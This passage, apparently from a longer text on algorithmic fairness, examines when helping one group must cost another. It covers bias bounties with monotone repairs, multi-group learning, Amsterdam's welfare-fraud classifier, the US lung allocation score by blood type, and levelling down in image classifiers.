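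Small groups may also be the last to benefit from a larger model. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) tested image classifiers of increasing size. Average error fell, but error on the worst-off group stayed at about 44% on one dataset and above 50% on another. By contrast, *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) found that larger models did not harm the worst-off group and sometimes helped it, most consistently when the models had already been trained on other data.

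Studies disagree about whether larger models help the worst-off group. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), larger image models performed slightly better overall on seven datasets but did not consistently help the worst-off group. In such cases, the balance of data between groups may matter more than model size. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) finds that larger models generally help minorities or leave them no worse off. It also proves, in a simple two-group setting, that removing some of the majority's data improves a large model's performance on the minority.

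A single enlargement is therefore weak evidence against a capacity limit. The designer should try several sizes, plot each group's outcome separately, and repeat the largest size with more balanced data. If B improves only after the rebalancing, the cause was the mix of data, and the designer should check whether the original model also improves with that mix before committing to a larger one.

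## Repairing one group without undoing earlier repairs

A designer can add a small piece to a shared model for each group it serves badly, instead of enlarging the whole model. Globus-Harris and colleagues turn this idea into a method that repeatedly patches a model without undoing earlier repairs. They call it a bias bounty, after the bug bounties that software companies pay to outsiders who find security flaws. An organisation opens a prediction model to outsiders, who look for groups it predicts badly and earn a reward for improving it. The method is for prediction, not reinforcement learning.

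### What a complaint must contain

A complaint consists of a rule g that determines who belongs to the group and a model h that predicts better for that group than the current model f. The organisation tests the pair on records it has kept back. If h has a lower error than f on the group, the pair is a certificate of sub-optimality.

The rule guards against cherry-picking. A list of a hundred cases that a model got wrong doesn't show that the model does badly on any wider group. But a rule also applies to people the complainant has never seen, so the organisation can check whether the problem extends to them.

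The better model, h, shows that improvement is possible. Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that without it, someone could complain about a group such as "blurry images", on which no model can do better. h doesn't have to be the best possible model for the group, so it may reveal only part of the shortfall. A group-specific oracle would be a natural choice for h.

### The update and its guarantees

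When the organisation accepts a pair, the new model uses h for everyone in g and the old model f for everyone else. Suppose the group makes up a share μ of the population, and h lowers its error rate by Δ. Nobody outside the group gets a different prediction, so the overall error rate falls by

μ × Δ.

If a group makes up 20% of the population and its error falls by 10 percentage points, the overall error falls by 2 points.

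The organisation sets a threshold ε and accepts a pair only if μΔ is at least ε. Since error cannot fall below zero, a model with a starting error of ℓ₀ can be updated at most ℓ₀/ε times. With a starting error of 25% and a threshold of 1 percentage point, the limit is 25 updates. If the organisation pays in proportion to μΔ, its total payments are limited for the same reason.

The threshold disadvantages small groups. If it is set at 1 point, a group that makes up 0.5% of the population can never qualify, even if h would correct every error in that group. Paying in proportion to μΔ also gives outsiders little reason to look for such groups.

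With many submissions, some pairs will look good on the test records by luck. The organisation therefore reveals only whether it accepted each pair, which limits what outsiders can learn about those records. The number of test records needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. At 95% confidence, allowing a million submissions instead of a thousand requires about 65% more records. But halving ε requires eight times as many, and a threshold of 10 points with a thousand submissions already requires about 690,000. Because the organisation works from a sample, each accepted pair is guaranteed to lower the true error by only ε/2, and the limit on updates becomes 2/ε.

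### How overlap undoes a repair

An update for one group changes nothing for people outside that group, but some people inside it may also belong to another group that an earlier update helped. Suppose groups 1 and 2 have 100 members each, and 40 people belong to both. The organisation has accepted model 1 for group 1 and now receives model 2 for group 2.

| Stage | Errors in group 1 only (60 people) | Errors in the overlap (40 people) | Errors in group 2 only (60 people) | Group 1 total | Group 2 total |
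|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 accepted | 6 | 4 | 30 | 10 | 34 |
| Model 2 accepted | 6 | 12 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| Group 1 sent back to model 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

Model 2 greatly improves predictions for group 2 and cuts the errors among all 160 people from 40 to 24. But it does worse than model 1 in the overlap, so group 1 loses most of its earlier gain. Sending everyone in group 1 back to model 1 reverses that loss and also helps group 2, because group 2's members in the overlap get the better predictions too. This lowers the total number of errors further, to 16.

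With two groups, this kind of repair always helps both. Group 1 can get worse only if the new model does worse in the overlap between the groups, so returning group 1 to its earlier model improves the overlap for both. With three or more groups, returning one to its earlier model can harm another, which may then need its own repair.

The monotone version of the algorithm automates these repairs. After each update, it compares the new model's error on each previously accepted group with the errors of all earlier versions on that group. If an earlier version did better by a large enough margin, the algorithm adds a rule that sends the group back to that version. The rule uses the whole earlier version rather than just the model originally submitted for the group, because later updates may have reduced the group's error further.

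Each repair has to pass the same test as any other submission, so it also lowers the overall error and counts towards the limit of 2/ε. Because of this limit, every chain of repairs must end.

The protection is approximate. A group's error can end up as much as ε/μ above the lowest it reached under any earlier version. If ε is 1 point, the limit is 2 points for a group containing half the population and 20 points for a group containing 5%. Groups that nobody has successfully submitted have no protection.

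### Tests on census data

Globus-Harris and colleagues tested the monotone version on four prediction tasks using 2018 US census data, such as employment in New York and income in Oregon. The datasets ranged from 21,918 to 196,966 people. They started with a deliberately crude model and submitted 11 groups one at a time, each defined by race, sex or age and paired with a decision tree trained only on that group.

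After the algorithm accepted a model for a group, that group's test error never rose. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the algorithm used the same 20% of the records to decide which updates and repairs to make. But repairs were common, so without them later updates would often have undone earlier gains. Error could still rise for groups that did not yet have an accepted model. In Oregon, it rose significantly for the group that includes Native Americans when the algorithm accepted models for young and middle-aged people.

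In New York, some repairs sent Black and Native American people to a version of the model from a later round than the one that added their own group's tree. That version was more accurate for them than a tree trained only on their group. Such a tree has the same weakness as small groups' oracles.

The order of submissions also mattered. When the researchers ran the New York task with the groups in a different order, the overall error changed by only 0.04 percentage points, but the error for Black people changed by 6.5 points and the error for middle-aged people by 4.5. The guarantee protects each group's gains within one sequence of updates, but a group can still end up with a higher error under some sequences than others.

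### Two classroom trials

In 2022, 83 students in 36 teams tried the method in a university course. Each team worked on its own copy of a model, and the trial left out the protection against lucky results. One of the most successful teams made 15 updates and reduced the overall error from 27.96% to 16.68%. The first two updates, for men and for women, had already brought it down to 16.98%. Since those two groups covered everyone, these two updates had in effect replaced the crude starting model.

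The other 13 updates lowered the overall error by only 0.3 points, though some greatly changed the results for a small group. The last update cut one group's error from 56% to 32%, but that group made up just 0.09% of the records. Those percentages fit a group of 25 people in which errors fell from 14 to 8, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

In a larger trial in 2023, 139 students worked in teams to improve one shared model that predicts income, using 485,906 census records from southern US states (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024, *Diversified Ensembling*). The teams submitted 6,914 pairs, but these led to only 20 accepted updates, from 11 teams. On separate test data, the shared model's final error was 17,010.49, about 0.01% lower than the 17,012.32 of the best model that any team built alone.

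The starting model was already fairly accurate, so the small gain doesn't show that the method would do little for a poor one. The trial also tested the repairs. Some later submissions improved the model's average performance over the whole population and would have replaced it entirely, but each triggered repairs because earlier versions still did better for some groups.

People found improvements more reliably than automated searches did. Excluding one team that submitted 3,137 pairs by brute force, 25.8% of the manual updates were accepted, compared with 13.6% of the automated ones. Many students chose groups they expected to face discrimination, such as women or African Americans. According to the paper, the value of this strategy is arguable, because finding an improvement often also required looking carefully at the data.

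### Why no group has to lose

The method avoids a trade-off because the model can grow with every repair and because a prediction for one person doesn't use up anything another person needs.

The text-message example shows the first reason. With one cut-off, the model could fully serve only two of the three groups. If it does not fully serve C, someone can submit the group "over 60" with the rule "send in the morning", and the updated model then serves all three. If the designer had to reduce the updated model to a single cut-off again, the trade-off would return.

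The second reason is a condition on how the designer measures error. In *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, Rothblum and Yona (2021) ask when one predictor can do nearly as well for each of several overlapping groups as that group's best available model. They assume that exactly one prediction is best for any person considered alone. Under this assumption, such a predictor is guaranteed to exist only if each person's best prediction depends on that person's inputs and chance of a "yes", not on the rest of the population.

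Their counterexample is a measure that penalises both errors and different treatment of similar people. Suppose the people in the overlap of two groups should get a "yes" and the other members of the first group a "no", but the measure treats them all as similar. The first group does best if everyone in it gets a "no", while the second does best if the overlap gets a "yes", so no predictor can satisfy both.

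A shared budget also breaks this condition, because whether the staff should call someone depends on who else needs a call. Suppose the programme is following its original policy, which makes no calls to C, and someone submits group C with a plan to call all 60 of its members. The plan raises C's benefit from 0 to 18 units, so it looks like a valid certificate. But the update rule would keep the 90 calls to A and B, so the staff would have to make 150 calls.

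Only 90 calls are available, so 60 have to come from A and B. If the staff take 30 from each, B gets nothing and the total falls from 42 to 33, just as it did when the designer doubled C's weight. Because an accepted submission has lowered the total, nothing limits the number of updates any more. Group B can now submit a plan for its own members, which again shifts the neglect to another group. Returning B to its earlier policy would require 30 calls that now go to C.

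The designer could accept only submissions that raise the total benefit within 90 calls. That would end the cycle, but C would never get a call, because 42 is already the highest possible total.

A bounty could still improve how the programme uses each group's own calls, as long as the designer requires that a submission use no more calls than the group already has. For example, someone could submit a better way of choosing whom to call within C, and no other group would lose.

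Even that rule is not enough when groups overlap. Suppose 20 calls go to people only in group 1, 10 to people in both groups and 20 to people only in group 2. A submission for group 2 moves the ten shared calls to people only in group 2, which leaves group 1 with 20 calls instead of 30. Returning group 1 to its old plan restores those ten calls, but people only in group 2 also keep the ten they gained, so the combined plan requires 60 calls when the programme has only 50.

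### Problems that a bounty cannot find

Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that their method can correct only errors that show up in the existing data. If the organisation has collected unrepresentative records from a group, the model may look accurate for that group and still fail most of its members. If the records lack the inputs needed to predict well for the group, nobody can submit a better model until those inputs are collected. Accepting new data from outsiders wouldn't easily solve this, because the organisation has no independent records to check it against.

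If many people have tried to improve predictions for a group and its error remains high, the organisation has some reason to collect better data about that group.

A bounty also rewards only better predictions of the target the organisation has already chosen. The hospital's health-risk score predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so a bounty for better cost predictions would have given outsiders little reason to investigate the difference in health that Obermeyer and colleagues found. The organisation has to choose the right target before it invites complaints.

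### Later methods and sequential decisions

Later work has reduced the amount of data needed. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) reports that the number of records needed by the update rule for bias bounties grows roughly as 1/ε³. The paper gives an algorithm for which the number grows as 1/ε², and proves that no method can do substantially better in general. At a threshold of 1 point (ε = 0.01), the new algorithm needs about one-hundredth as many records, ignoring constants and logarithms.

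This algorithm works with a class of possible groups fixed in advance, whereas a bounty lets people propose any group at any time. The algorithm also has to search over groups and models together, and Okoroafor proves that this can be computationally intractable even when searching over either alone is easy.

Deng, Hsu and Liu (2024), in *Group-wise oracle-efficient algorithms for online multi-group learning*, study predictions for cases that arrive one after another. Their algorithms keep errors low on many overlapping groups without listing them all. But the method doesn't cover actions that change which cases arrive later.

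*Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (Hussing, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest counterpart to combining several models for sequential decisions. In each situation, the method follows whichever existing policy has the highest expected reward from that point on. If those rewards are estimated accurately, the combined policy is at least as good as the best single policy. In one example, a policy that always goes left and another that always goes right each earn at most 2 units in total, while switching between them earns 1 unit at every step.

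The combined policy can still be far from the best possible, and small errors in estimating the expected rewards can eliminate nearly all of the gain. The method also assumes a single reward. If two groups would benefit from different actions in the same situation, it offers no way to choose between them.

Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, treat each situation as belonging to one or more groups, and a reward earned there counts for all of them. They aim either to maximise the total reward while keeping every group's reward above a minimum, or to maximise the worst-off group's reward.

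Their method resembles the repeated reward patches in the call programme. In each round, it gives more weight to groups below the minimum and trains a policy for the new weights. It then chooses at random among the policies from all the rounds, instead of keeping only the latest, so that the groups' average rewards meet the minimum. In simulations on artificial networks, with groups defined by how many connections each point had, the average shortfall was low for every group.

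The call programme shows why keeping the earlier policies helps. The designer's patches produced three policies in turn, each leaving one group with nothing. If the staff rotated among those three, each group would average 30 calls a week. Group A's benefit would still fall from 30 units to 15, so rotating shares out a genuine trade-off.

Averages can also hide weeks in which a group gets no calls. Eaton and colleagues suggest penalising each policy for any shortfall below the minimum, without letting a surplus under one policy make up for a shortfall under another.

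## Two deployed systems that were patched

The city of Amsterdam and the US organ transplant network each changed a system to help one group, and records show what happened to other groups afterwards. Amsterdam's system was a classifier and the network's is a points formula, so neither involves reinforcement learning. But the weights on the classifier's training data and the points in the formula play the same role as the terms of a reward, so changing them is a reward patch.

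### Choosing welfare applications to investigate

Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, selected welfare applications for investigation. An investigation can be distressing even when it finds nothing wrong, because officials may demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings or visit their homes. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those cases, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city gave journalists the model and let them design tests.

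The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Each case was labeled as "investigation-worthy" or not, and the city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labeled investigation-worthy, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and earlier benefits, but not gender or nationality. If an application's risk score was above 0.56, the model sent it for investigation.

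The city compared groups by their false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by all applicants in that group. It chose this measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women. The city's caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

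The city then reweighted the training data. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the link in the data between a non-Western nationality and a problem application, so the retrained model was less likely to rely on facts correlated with nationality. In testing, the false positive shares of the two groups became almost equal. The city did not try to correct any other bias.

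The pilot on live applications followed in 2023. It ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register. In that public entry, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

In the pilot, the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. It led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot in November 2023. Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

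### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Lighthouse Reports concludes that the city faced "two sets of unavoidable tradeoffs", one between measures of fairness and the other between groups. A theorem supports part of the claim about measures but does not apply to the claim about groups.

The theorem concerns the errors a model makes in groups with different base rates. A group's base rate, p, is the share of its applications that really are investigation-worthy. Three other quantities describe how the model treats the group:

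- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with nothing wrong whom the model flags.
- The false discovery rate (FDR) is the share of flagged people who have nothing wrong.
- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of investigation-worthy applications that the model flags.

As a share of the whole group, the people wrongly flagged are FPR × (1 − p), and those rightly flagged are TPR × p. The ratio of wrong flags to right ones is also FDR / (1 − FDR), so

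FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × TPR.

If two groups have different base rates but the same false discovery rate and true positive rate, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone correctly. Alexandra Chouldechova published this result, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar one for risk scores. So when base rates differ, an imperfect model can't be fair by all of these measures.

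Lighthouse Reports goes further and says that reducing the gap in false positive rates will "invariably" widen the gap on another measure. This doesn't follow. Its figures for the city's first model imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for others. The table below shows that model's results for 100 applicants in each group, rounded to whole people, next to those of a more accurate, invented model.

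| Model and group | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, Dutch | 21 | 14 | 26% | 40% |
| First model, non-Dutch | 35 | 18 | 45% | 34% |
| Invented model, Dutch | 25 | 10 | 19% | 29% |
| Invented model, non-Dutch | 35 | 12 | 30% | 26% |

The invented model narrows the gap in false positive rates from 19 points to 11, the gap in false discovery rates from 6 points to 3, and the gap in the share of people flagged from 18 points to 12. Both groups have fewer needless investigations, and the city finds more of the problem applications. The gaps can't all reach zero, but they can shrink together if a better model exists. Nobody has shown whether one existed for Amsterdam.

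Some measures don't conflict. If a model flagged 35 people in each group, 12 of them wrongly, the groups would have the same share flagged, the same false discovery rate and the same false positive share, the measure the city had chosen. Only the false positive and true positive rates would differ. After the reweighting, Lighthouse Reports found a smaller gap in false positive rates and a much larger one in false discovery rates, though another patch might have done better.

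### Did parents have to lose?

The evidence for a trade-off between groups comes mainly from full-time parents. Even before the reweighting, parents with nothing wrong in their applications were more likely to be flagged than non-parents in the same position, and the difference was larger afterwards. The city had not noticed because its bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children.

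The theorem limits how many measures can be equal across groups. It doesn't imply that wrongly flagging fewer people with a migration background must mean wrongly flagging more parents.

A wider gap also doesn't show that parents were worse off. Suppose that, among people who should not have been flagged, the model had flagged 40% of parents and 30% of non-parents, and the reweighting cut these rates to 38% and 25%. The gap would have grown from 10 points to 13 even though both groups were wrongly flagged less often. To find out whether the patch harmed parents, the city would have to compare the rate for parents before and after it.

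The total number of wrongful investigations depends on where the city sets the threshold. Raising it above 0.56 would give no group more wrongful flags and most groups fewer, but the model would also miss more problem applications. Groups can face a trade-off over wrongful flags only once the city has decided how many problem applications it needs to find.

Even so, there may have been a genuine trade-off. Smart Check did not receive nationality or parenthood as inputs, and Wang, Hsu and colleagues proved that a classifier without access to group membership sometimes can't serve two groups equally well. For example, if many parents and many migrants have had several addresses, changing the weight given to the number of addresses affects both groups. Lighthouse Reports' findings are consistent with such a limit but don't demonstrate one.

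### Other explanations for the reversal

The reversal in the pilot could have had several causes unrelated to any trade-off.

The threshold was probably too low. Lighthouse Reports points out that wrongful flags greatly outnumbered missed cases in the pilot, as one would expect from a model trained on data in which more than half the cases were worth investigating. It says that a higher threshold would have dealt with the excess flags, but that the low threshold does not explain the reversed bias as easily. A low threshold can reverse a bias, though, if many people in one group score just above it. For example, a model might wrongly flag 4% of Dutch applicants and 8% of non-Dutch applicants at a high threshold, but 30% of Dutch applicants and 24% of non-Dutch applicants at a low one. The city could check this by recalculating the results at several thresholds.

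The applicants may also have changed between the test period and the pilot. Such changes can affect the city's measure even when the model treats people with nothing wrong the same in both groups. Suppose the model flags 30% of these people in each group, but 95% of Dutch applicants and 80% of other applicants have nothing wrong. The false positive shares are then 28.5% and 24%, so Dutch applicants appear 19% more likely to be wrongly flagged.

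Poor labels could distort both the model and the measurement of its errors, because staff judgements were used both to train the model and to decide which flags counted as wrong. If investigators wrongly found fault with more applicants from one group, fewer of that group's flags would be recorded as mistakes, and the model would seem to treat the group better than it did.

Chance could also explain the difference, because the pilot covered only about 1,600 applications. If half came from women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men, a rate 22% higher for women would be a difference of 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.1 points. If it wrongly flagged 20% of men, the difference would be 4.4 points and the margin 4.1. The published percentages aren't enough to tell whether the bias against women was real.

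The city could have tested the trade-off directly by mapping the Pareto front. To do this, it would have retrained the model with many combinations of weights for nationality and parenthood, adjusted each version to find the same number of problem applications, and counted the wrongful flags in every group. A version with fewer wrongful flags for parents and no more for any other group would have shown that the loss was avoidable. The city could also have trained a group-specific oracle on parents alone, adjusted to find the same number of problem applications, to see how many of the wrongful flags for parents a better model could avoid. Lighthouse Reports, the Pulitzer Center and the Algorithm Register entry do not report either test.

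### Points for donor lungs

In lung transplants, one patient's gain can be another's loss, because a donated lung can't go to two people. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules that decide which US patient is offered each donated lung. In March 2023 it replaced its priority categories with a score out of 100, a weighted sum of factors such as medical urgency, expected survival after a transplant and distance from the donor.

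Patients with type O blood can generally receive lungs only from type O donors, who make up half of all donors, but type O lungs can go to patients of any blood type. The old system usually offered lungs first to patients with the donor's blood type, which kept most type O lungs for type O patients. The new score dropped that rule and gave extra points to patients compatible with fewer donors.

| Patient's blood type | Compatible donors | Points in March 2023 | Points from September 2023 |
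|---|---|---|---|
| O | 50% | 0.46 | 5.00 |
| B | 62% | 0.24 | 2.24 |
| A | 86% | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| AB | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Blood type officially had a weight of 5, but in March no patient could get more than 0.46 points for it. *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) explains that the committee used one steep curve for blood type, height and antibodies to give the largest boost to the patients who were hardest to match. A patient incompatible with half of all donors got only 9.1% of the available points.

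Type O therefore led type A by about 0.4 points, which was small compared with the differences between patients on everything else. *Lung Continuous Distribution One Year Monitoring Report* (Weiss and Hawkins, 2024) shows that without the blood type points, the middle half of transplant recipients had scores between 28.8 and 33.2, a range of 4.4 points.

### Trade-off curves from a faulty simulation

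The committee had considered giving blood type more weight. In March 2021, it saw an analysis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that plotted the estimated transplant rate for each blood type against the weight on patients' biology. In a separate simulation, transplant rates for type O rose under every version of the score being considered. The committee concluded that extra weight might give type O patients too much priority and disadvantage patients with other blood types.

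That second simulation mistakenly let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type. It left out the limit that made type O patients hard to match, so some of the transplants it predicted for them were impossible under any policy. The live system applied the limit correctly, according to *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*, a notice from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network.

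In the first three months of the new score, transplants fell from 308 to 276 for type O patients and rose for every other blood type. Swanner reports that type O patients' share of transplants fell from 45.8% to 35.4%, although they remained about half of the waiting list. These figures imply that total transplants rose from about 670 to about 780. That increase was large enough for type O patients to have kept their 308 while the other groups together still gained.

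The designers had wanted the formula to benefit hard-to-match patients, and they changed it within months of seeing the result. The original points were a misspecified reward by the definition used here.

### Choosing the amended points

For the correction, an MIT team used an older version of the simulator with the blood type error fixed. The committee's leaders reviewed 11 ways of awarding the blood type points, and the committee received an analysis of blood type weights from 0% to 20% of the score. Keeping the weight at 5% and changing the curve used to award the points generally helped type O patients more than only raising the weight, without increasing overall deaths on the waiting list. Changing the form of the objective had also worked better than only raising a weight in the call programme.

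The committee also checked its options against records of past offers. It reordered the lists of patients by each proposed score and assumed that whoever now stood in the original recipient's position would accept the lungs. It estimated that a linear scale giving type O the full 5 points would have increased the median distance between donor and transplant hospitals from 359 to 467 nautical miles. The chosen scale also gave type O the full 5 points but gave types A and B fewer, and its estimated median distance was 409 nautical miles.

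The network's board approved the change on 22 September 2023, and it took effect five days later. According to OPTN's policy notice, *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023), the change aimed to make access more proportional to each blood type's share of the waiting list. The committee's meeting notes from that month (OPTN, 2023) record a member's comment that the main concern seemed to be that type O patients would gain too many points.

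### What happened to the other blood types

Weiss and Hawkins compare three periods of 163 days each: before the new score, under the original points and under the amended ones.

| Patient's blood type | Transplants before the new score | With the original points | With the amended points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 484 | 585 | 486 |
| AB | 47 | 61 | 40 |
| B | 141 | 194 | 151 |
| O | 570 | 568 | 674 |
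| Total | 1,242 | 1,408 | 1,351 |

After the amendment, type O patients received 106 more lung transplants, and patients with types A, B and AB received 163 fewer. The amendment can't account for all of that loss, because the total also fell by 57. Of the 163 lost transplants, 114 would have used lungs from type O donors, so they could have been lost to type O patients. The other 49 would have used lungs from donors of types A, B and AB, which type O patients can't receive, so that part of the loss probably reflects a change in the supply of donors.

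Whether types A and B lost also depends on which earlier period is used for comparison. They had far fewer transplants under the amended points than under the original ones, but type A had 2 more and type B had 10 more than before the new score was introduced. Type AB had 7 fewer than before the new score, though the group is so small that this may mean little. A type A patient could fairly object to losing priority in September 2023, and a type O patient could reply that the other groups had held that priority for only six months.

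Transplant counts don't account for how many patients are waiting. For type O, the number of transplants per 100 patient-years of waiting fell from 256 to 218 under the original points and rose to 263 under the amended ones. For type A, it rose from 324 to 470, then fell to 437. Type O patients still had the lowest rate, but the score was not designed to equalize the rates, since 5 points can't outweigh a large difference in medical urgency.

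The shorter comparison by Weiss and Weibel (2024) in *Lung Continuous Distribution* shows the same pattern, with a nearly constant total. There were 739 transplants in the first three months after the amendment and 736 in the three months before it. Type O patients received 37 more transplants, while type A, B and AB patients received 9, 21 and 4 fewer.

### Estimating the effect of the amendment alone

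In *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025) estimated what would have happened if the amended points had applied from the start. They modelled how blood type, medical urgency, height and other factors affected a patient's chance of a transplant in each period. They then applied the later period's rates to the 2,803 adults who had waited under the original points, scaling the rates to keep the total number of transplants the same.

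| Patient's blood type | Change in transplants | Change in deaths or removals for worsening health |
|---|---|---|
| A | −48.5 | +4.1 |
| AB | about 0 | 0 |
| B | −9.5 | +0.7 |
| O | +57.8 | −4.6 |

Lyden and colleagues held the total number of transplants fixed, so any gain for type O in this table had to come from other blood types. The estimates therefore show which groups lost transplants, but they aren't evidence that some group had to lose them. That follows from the scarcity of lungs. The method did not fix the total number of deaths, yet the estimated total was almost the same under either set of points, at about 105. On these estimates, the amendment shifted deaths as well as transplants between blood types.

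Lyden and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. It assumes that the amendment did not affect how many donor lungs hospitals used, and that differences in donors between the two periods did not cause the changes in patients' relative chances. The results were similar when the analysis covered only the first four months of each period.

Other estimates of the harm to type O patients compare different things. The network estimated a shortfall of roughly 35 transplants in the first three months, and a University of Colorado team calculated that type O patients had probably missed 138 transplants because of the error, according to Medical Xpress (2024). Lyden and colleagues' figure of 57.8 covers about six and a half months and compares the original points with the amended ones, not with the old system.

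Tall patients receive transplants faster than short ones, and the amendment also narrowed this gap, although nobody had changed the points for height. Under the original points, a patient 175 cm tall had a transplant rate 1.65 times that of a similar patient 160 cm tall. Under the amended points, the ratio was 1.42. Lyden and colleagues explain that changing one part of a combined score affects how much every other part matters, sometimes in ways that are hard to predict. The widened gap for parents in Amsterdam may have arisen in a similar way.

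### Comparing the two cases

In the lung case, the reward was wrong, but correcting it still involved a genuine trade-off. The original points gave type O patients less than the designers intended, and fixing this meant giving them type O lungs that would otherwise have gone to patients with other blood types. The network could establish this because it recorded the blood type of every donor and recipient, and the amendment changed only the blood type points.

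These records don't prove that the amended points are on the Pareto front. The simulations covered a limited set of scoring rules, and a different rule might reduce deaths in every group. The supply of lungs isn't completely fixed either. Hospitals transplant only about 17% of the lungs that deceased organ donors could provide. Many of the rest may be unusable, but a policy that got more lungs transplanted could help patients with one blood type without harming the others.

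In Amsterdam, reweighting the training data removed the targeted bias in testing, and the pilot then showed a bias in the opposite direction. This was a good reason not to rely on the model. But the city also used the model on new applicants and relied on disputed labels, so the effect of the reweighting can't be isolated from the results. The total number of correct decisions wasn't fixed either, so a gain for one group didn't automatically mean a loss for another. Lighthouse Reports may be right that some group had to lose, but showing this would require comparing the model with other possible models.

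## Choosing the redesign, and the cost of a wrong diagnosis

Amsterdam stopped using Smart Check without finding out whether a better model could have reduced wrongful flags for one group without adding them for another. If a designer mistakes a fixable fault for a genuine trade-off, a group bears an avoidable loss. A designer who instead mistakes a genuine trade-off for a fault may keep revising the reward in search of a solution that doesn't exist.

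### Accepting a loss that no group had to bear

In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested seven published fairness methods and found that none produced a trade-off in which the best-served group lost accuracy and the worst-served group gained it. Research on fairness in image recognition often assumes that this trade-off is necessary to help the worst-served group.

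Their classifiers recognised 13 attributes, such as glasses, a hat or a smile, in photographs of faces. The two groups were faces labelled male in the dataset and all other faces. The researchers compared each fairness method with a matching classifier trained without it. All seven methods lowered average accuracy for the worse-served group, by between 0.1 and 5.1 percentage points. Six also lowered it for the better-served group, and the seventh raised it by only 0.03 points.

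One of the seven methods penalises a classifier during training for detecting an attribute more often in one group than in the other. The table compares this method with using no fairness method and with an alternative that Zietlow and colleagues propose. The detection rate is how often the classifier recognises an attribute in faces that have it.

| Measure | No fairness method | Penalty for unequal detection | Extra generated images |
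|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, better-served group | 94.5% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Accuracy, worse-served group | 90.1% | 87.9% | 90.4% |
| Detection rate, better-served group | 73.9% | 56.1% | 73.4% |
| Detection rate, worse-served group | 61.3% | 52.3% | 58.3% |
| Gap in detection rates | 12.5 points | 3.8 points | 15.1 points |

The penalty closed most of the gap in detection rates, but only because the rate fell by 18 points for the better-served group and by 9 points for the worse-served group. Overall accuracy fell from 92.5% to 91.1%, so a designer who looked only at accuracy and the gap could easily have concluded that fairness had required a small loss of accuracy.

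Zietlow and colleagues attribute the result to model size. A large image classifier learns its training images almost perfectly, so it makes hardly any errors on them for either group, and a fairness penalty has little to correct. The gap appears on new images, because the classifier generalises less well for one group. None of the methods used images kept out of training to find where that happened. The methods could still reduce the gap by weakening the classifier, since one that guesses at random has the same detection rate for every group. Smaller models make many errors even on their training data, so balancing errors there can carry over to new cases.

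If poor generalisation is the cause, more varied training data should help. The alternative in the last column generates new faces by blending similar ones. It raised accuracy for both groups, so by that measure the original classifier was dominated. But the gains are only 0.1 and 0.2 points, and the paper reports each classifier at the point in training where the worse-served group did best, which makes such small differences less reliable. The worse-served group's detection rate also fell by 3 points, so the change is not a Pareto improvement for anyone who cares mainly about detection.

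A trade-off did appear when Zietlow and colleagues split each group again by whether a face had the attribute. Concentrating the generated images on whichever of the four groups was doing worst raised the lowest accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. Overall accuracy is an average over the groups, so accuracy must have fallen for at least one of them. This is what we would expect if the classifier became more likely to predict that an attribute is present, which raises accuracy on faces that have it and lowers accuracy on faces that don't.

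### The argument over levelling down

Philosophers use "levelling down" to mean reducing inequality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that common fairness methods level down by default, and that doing so is rarely justified.

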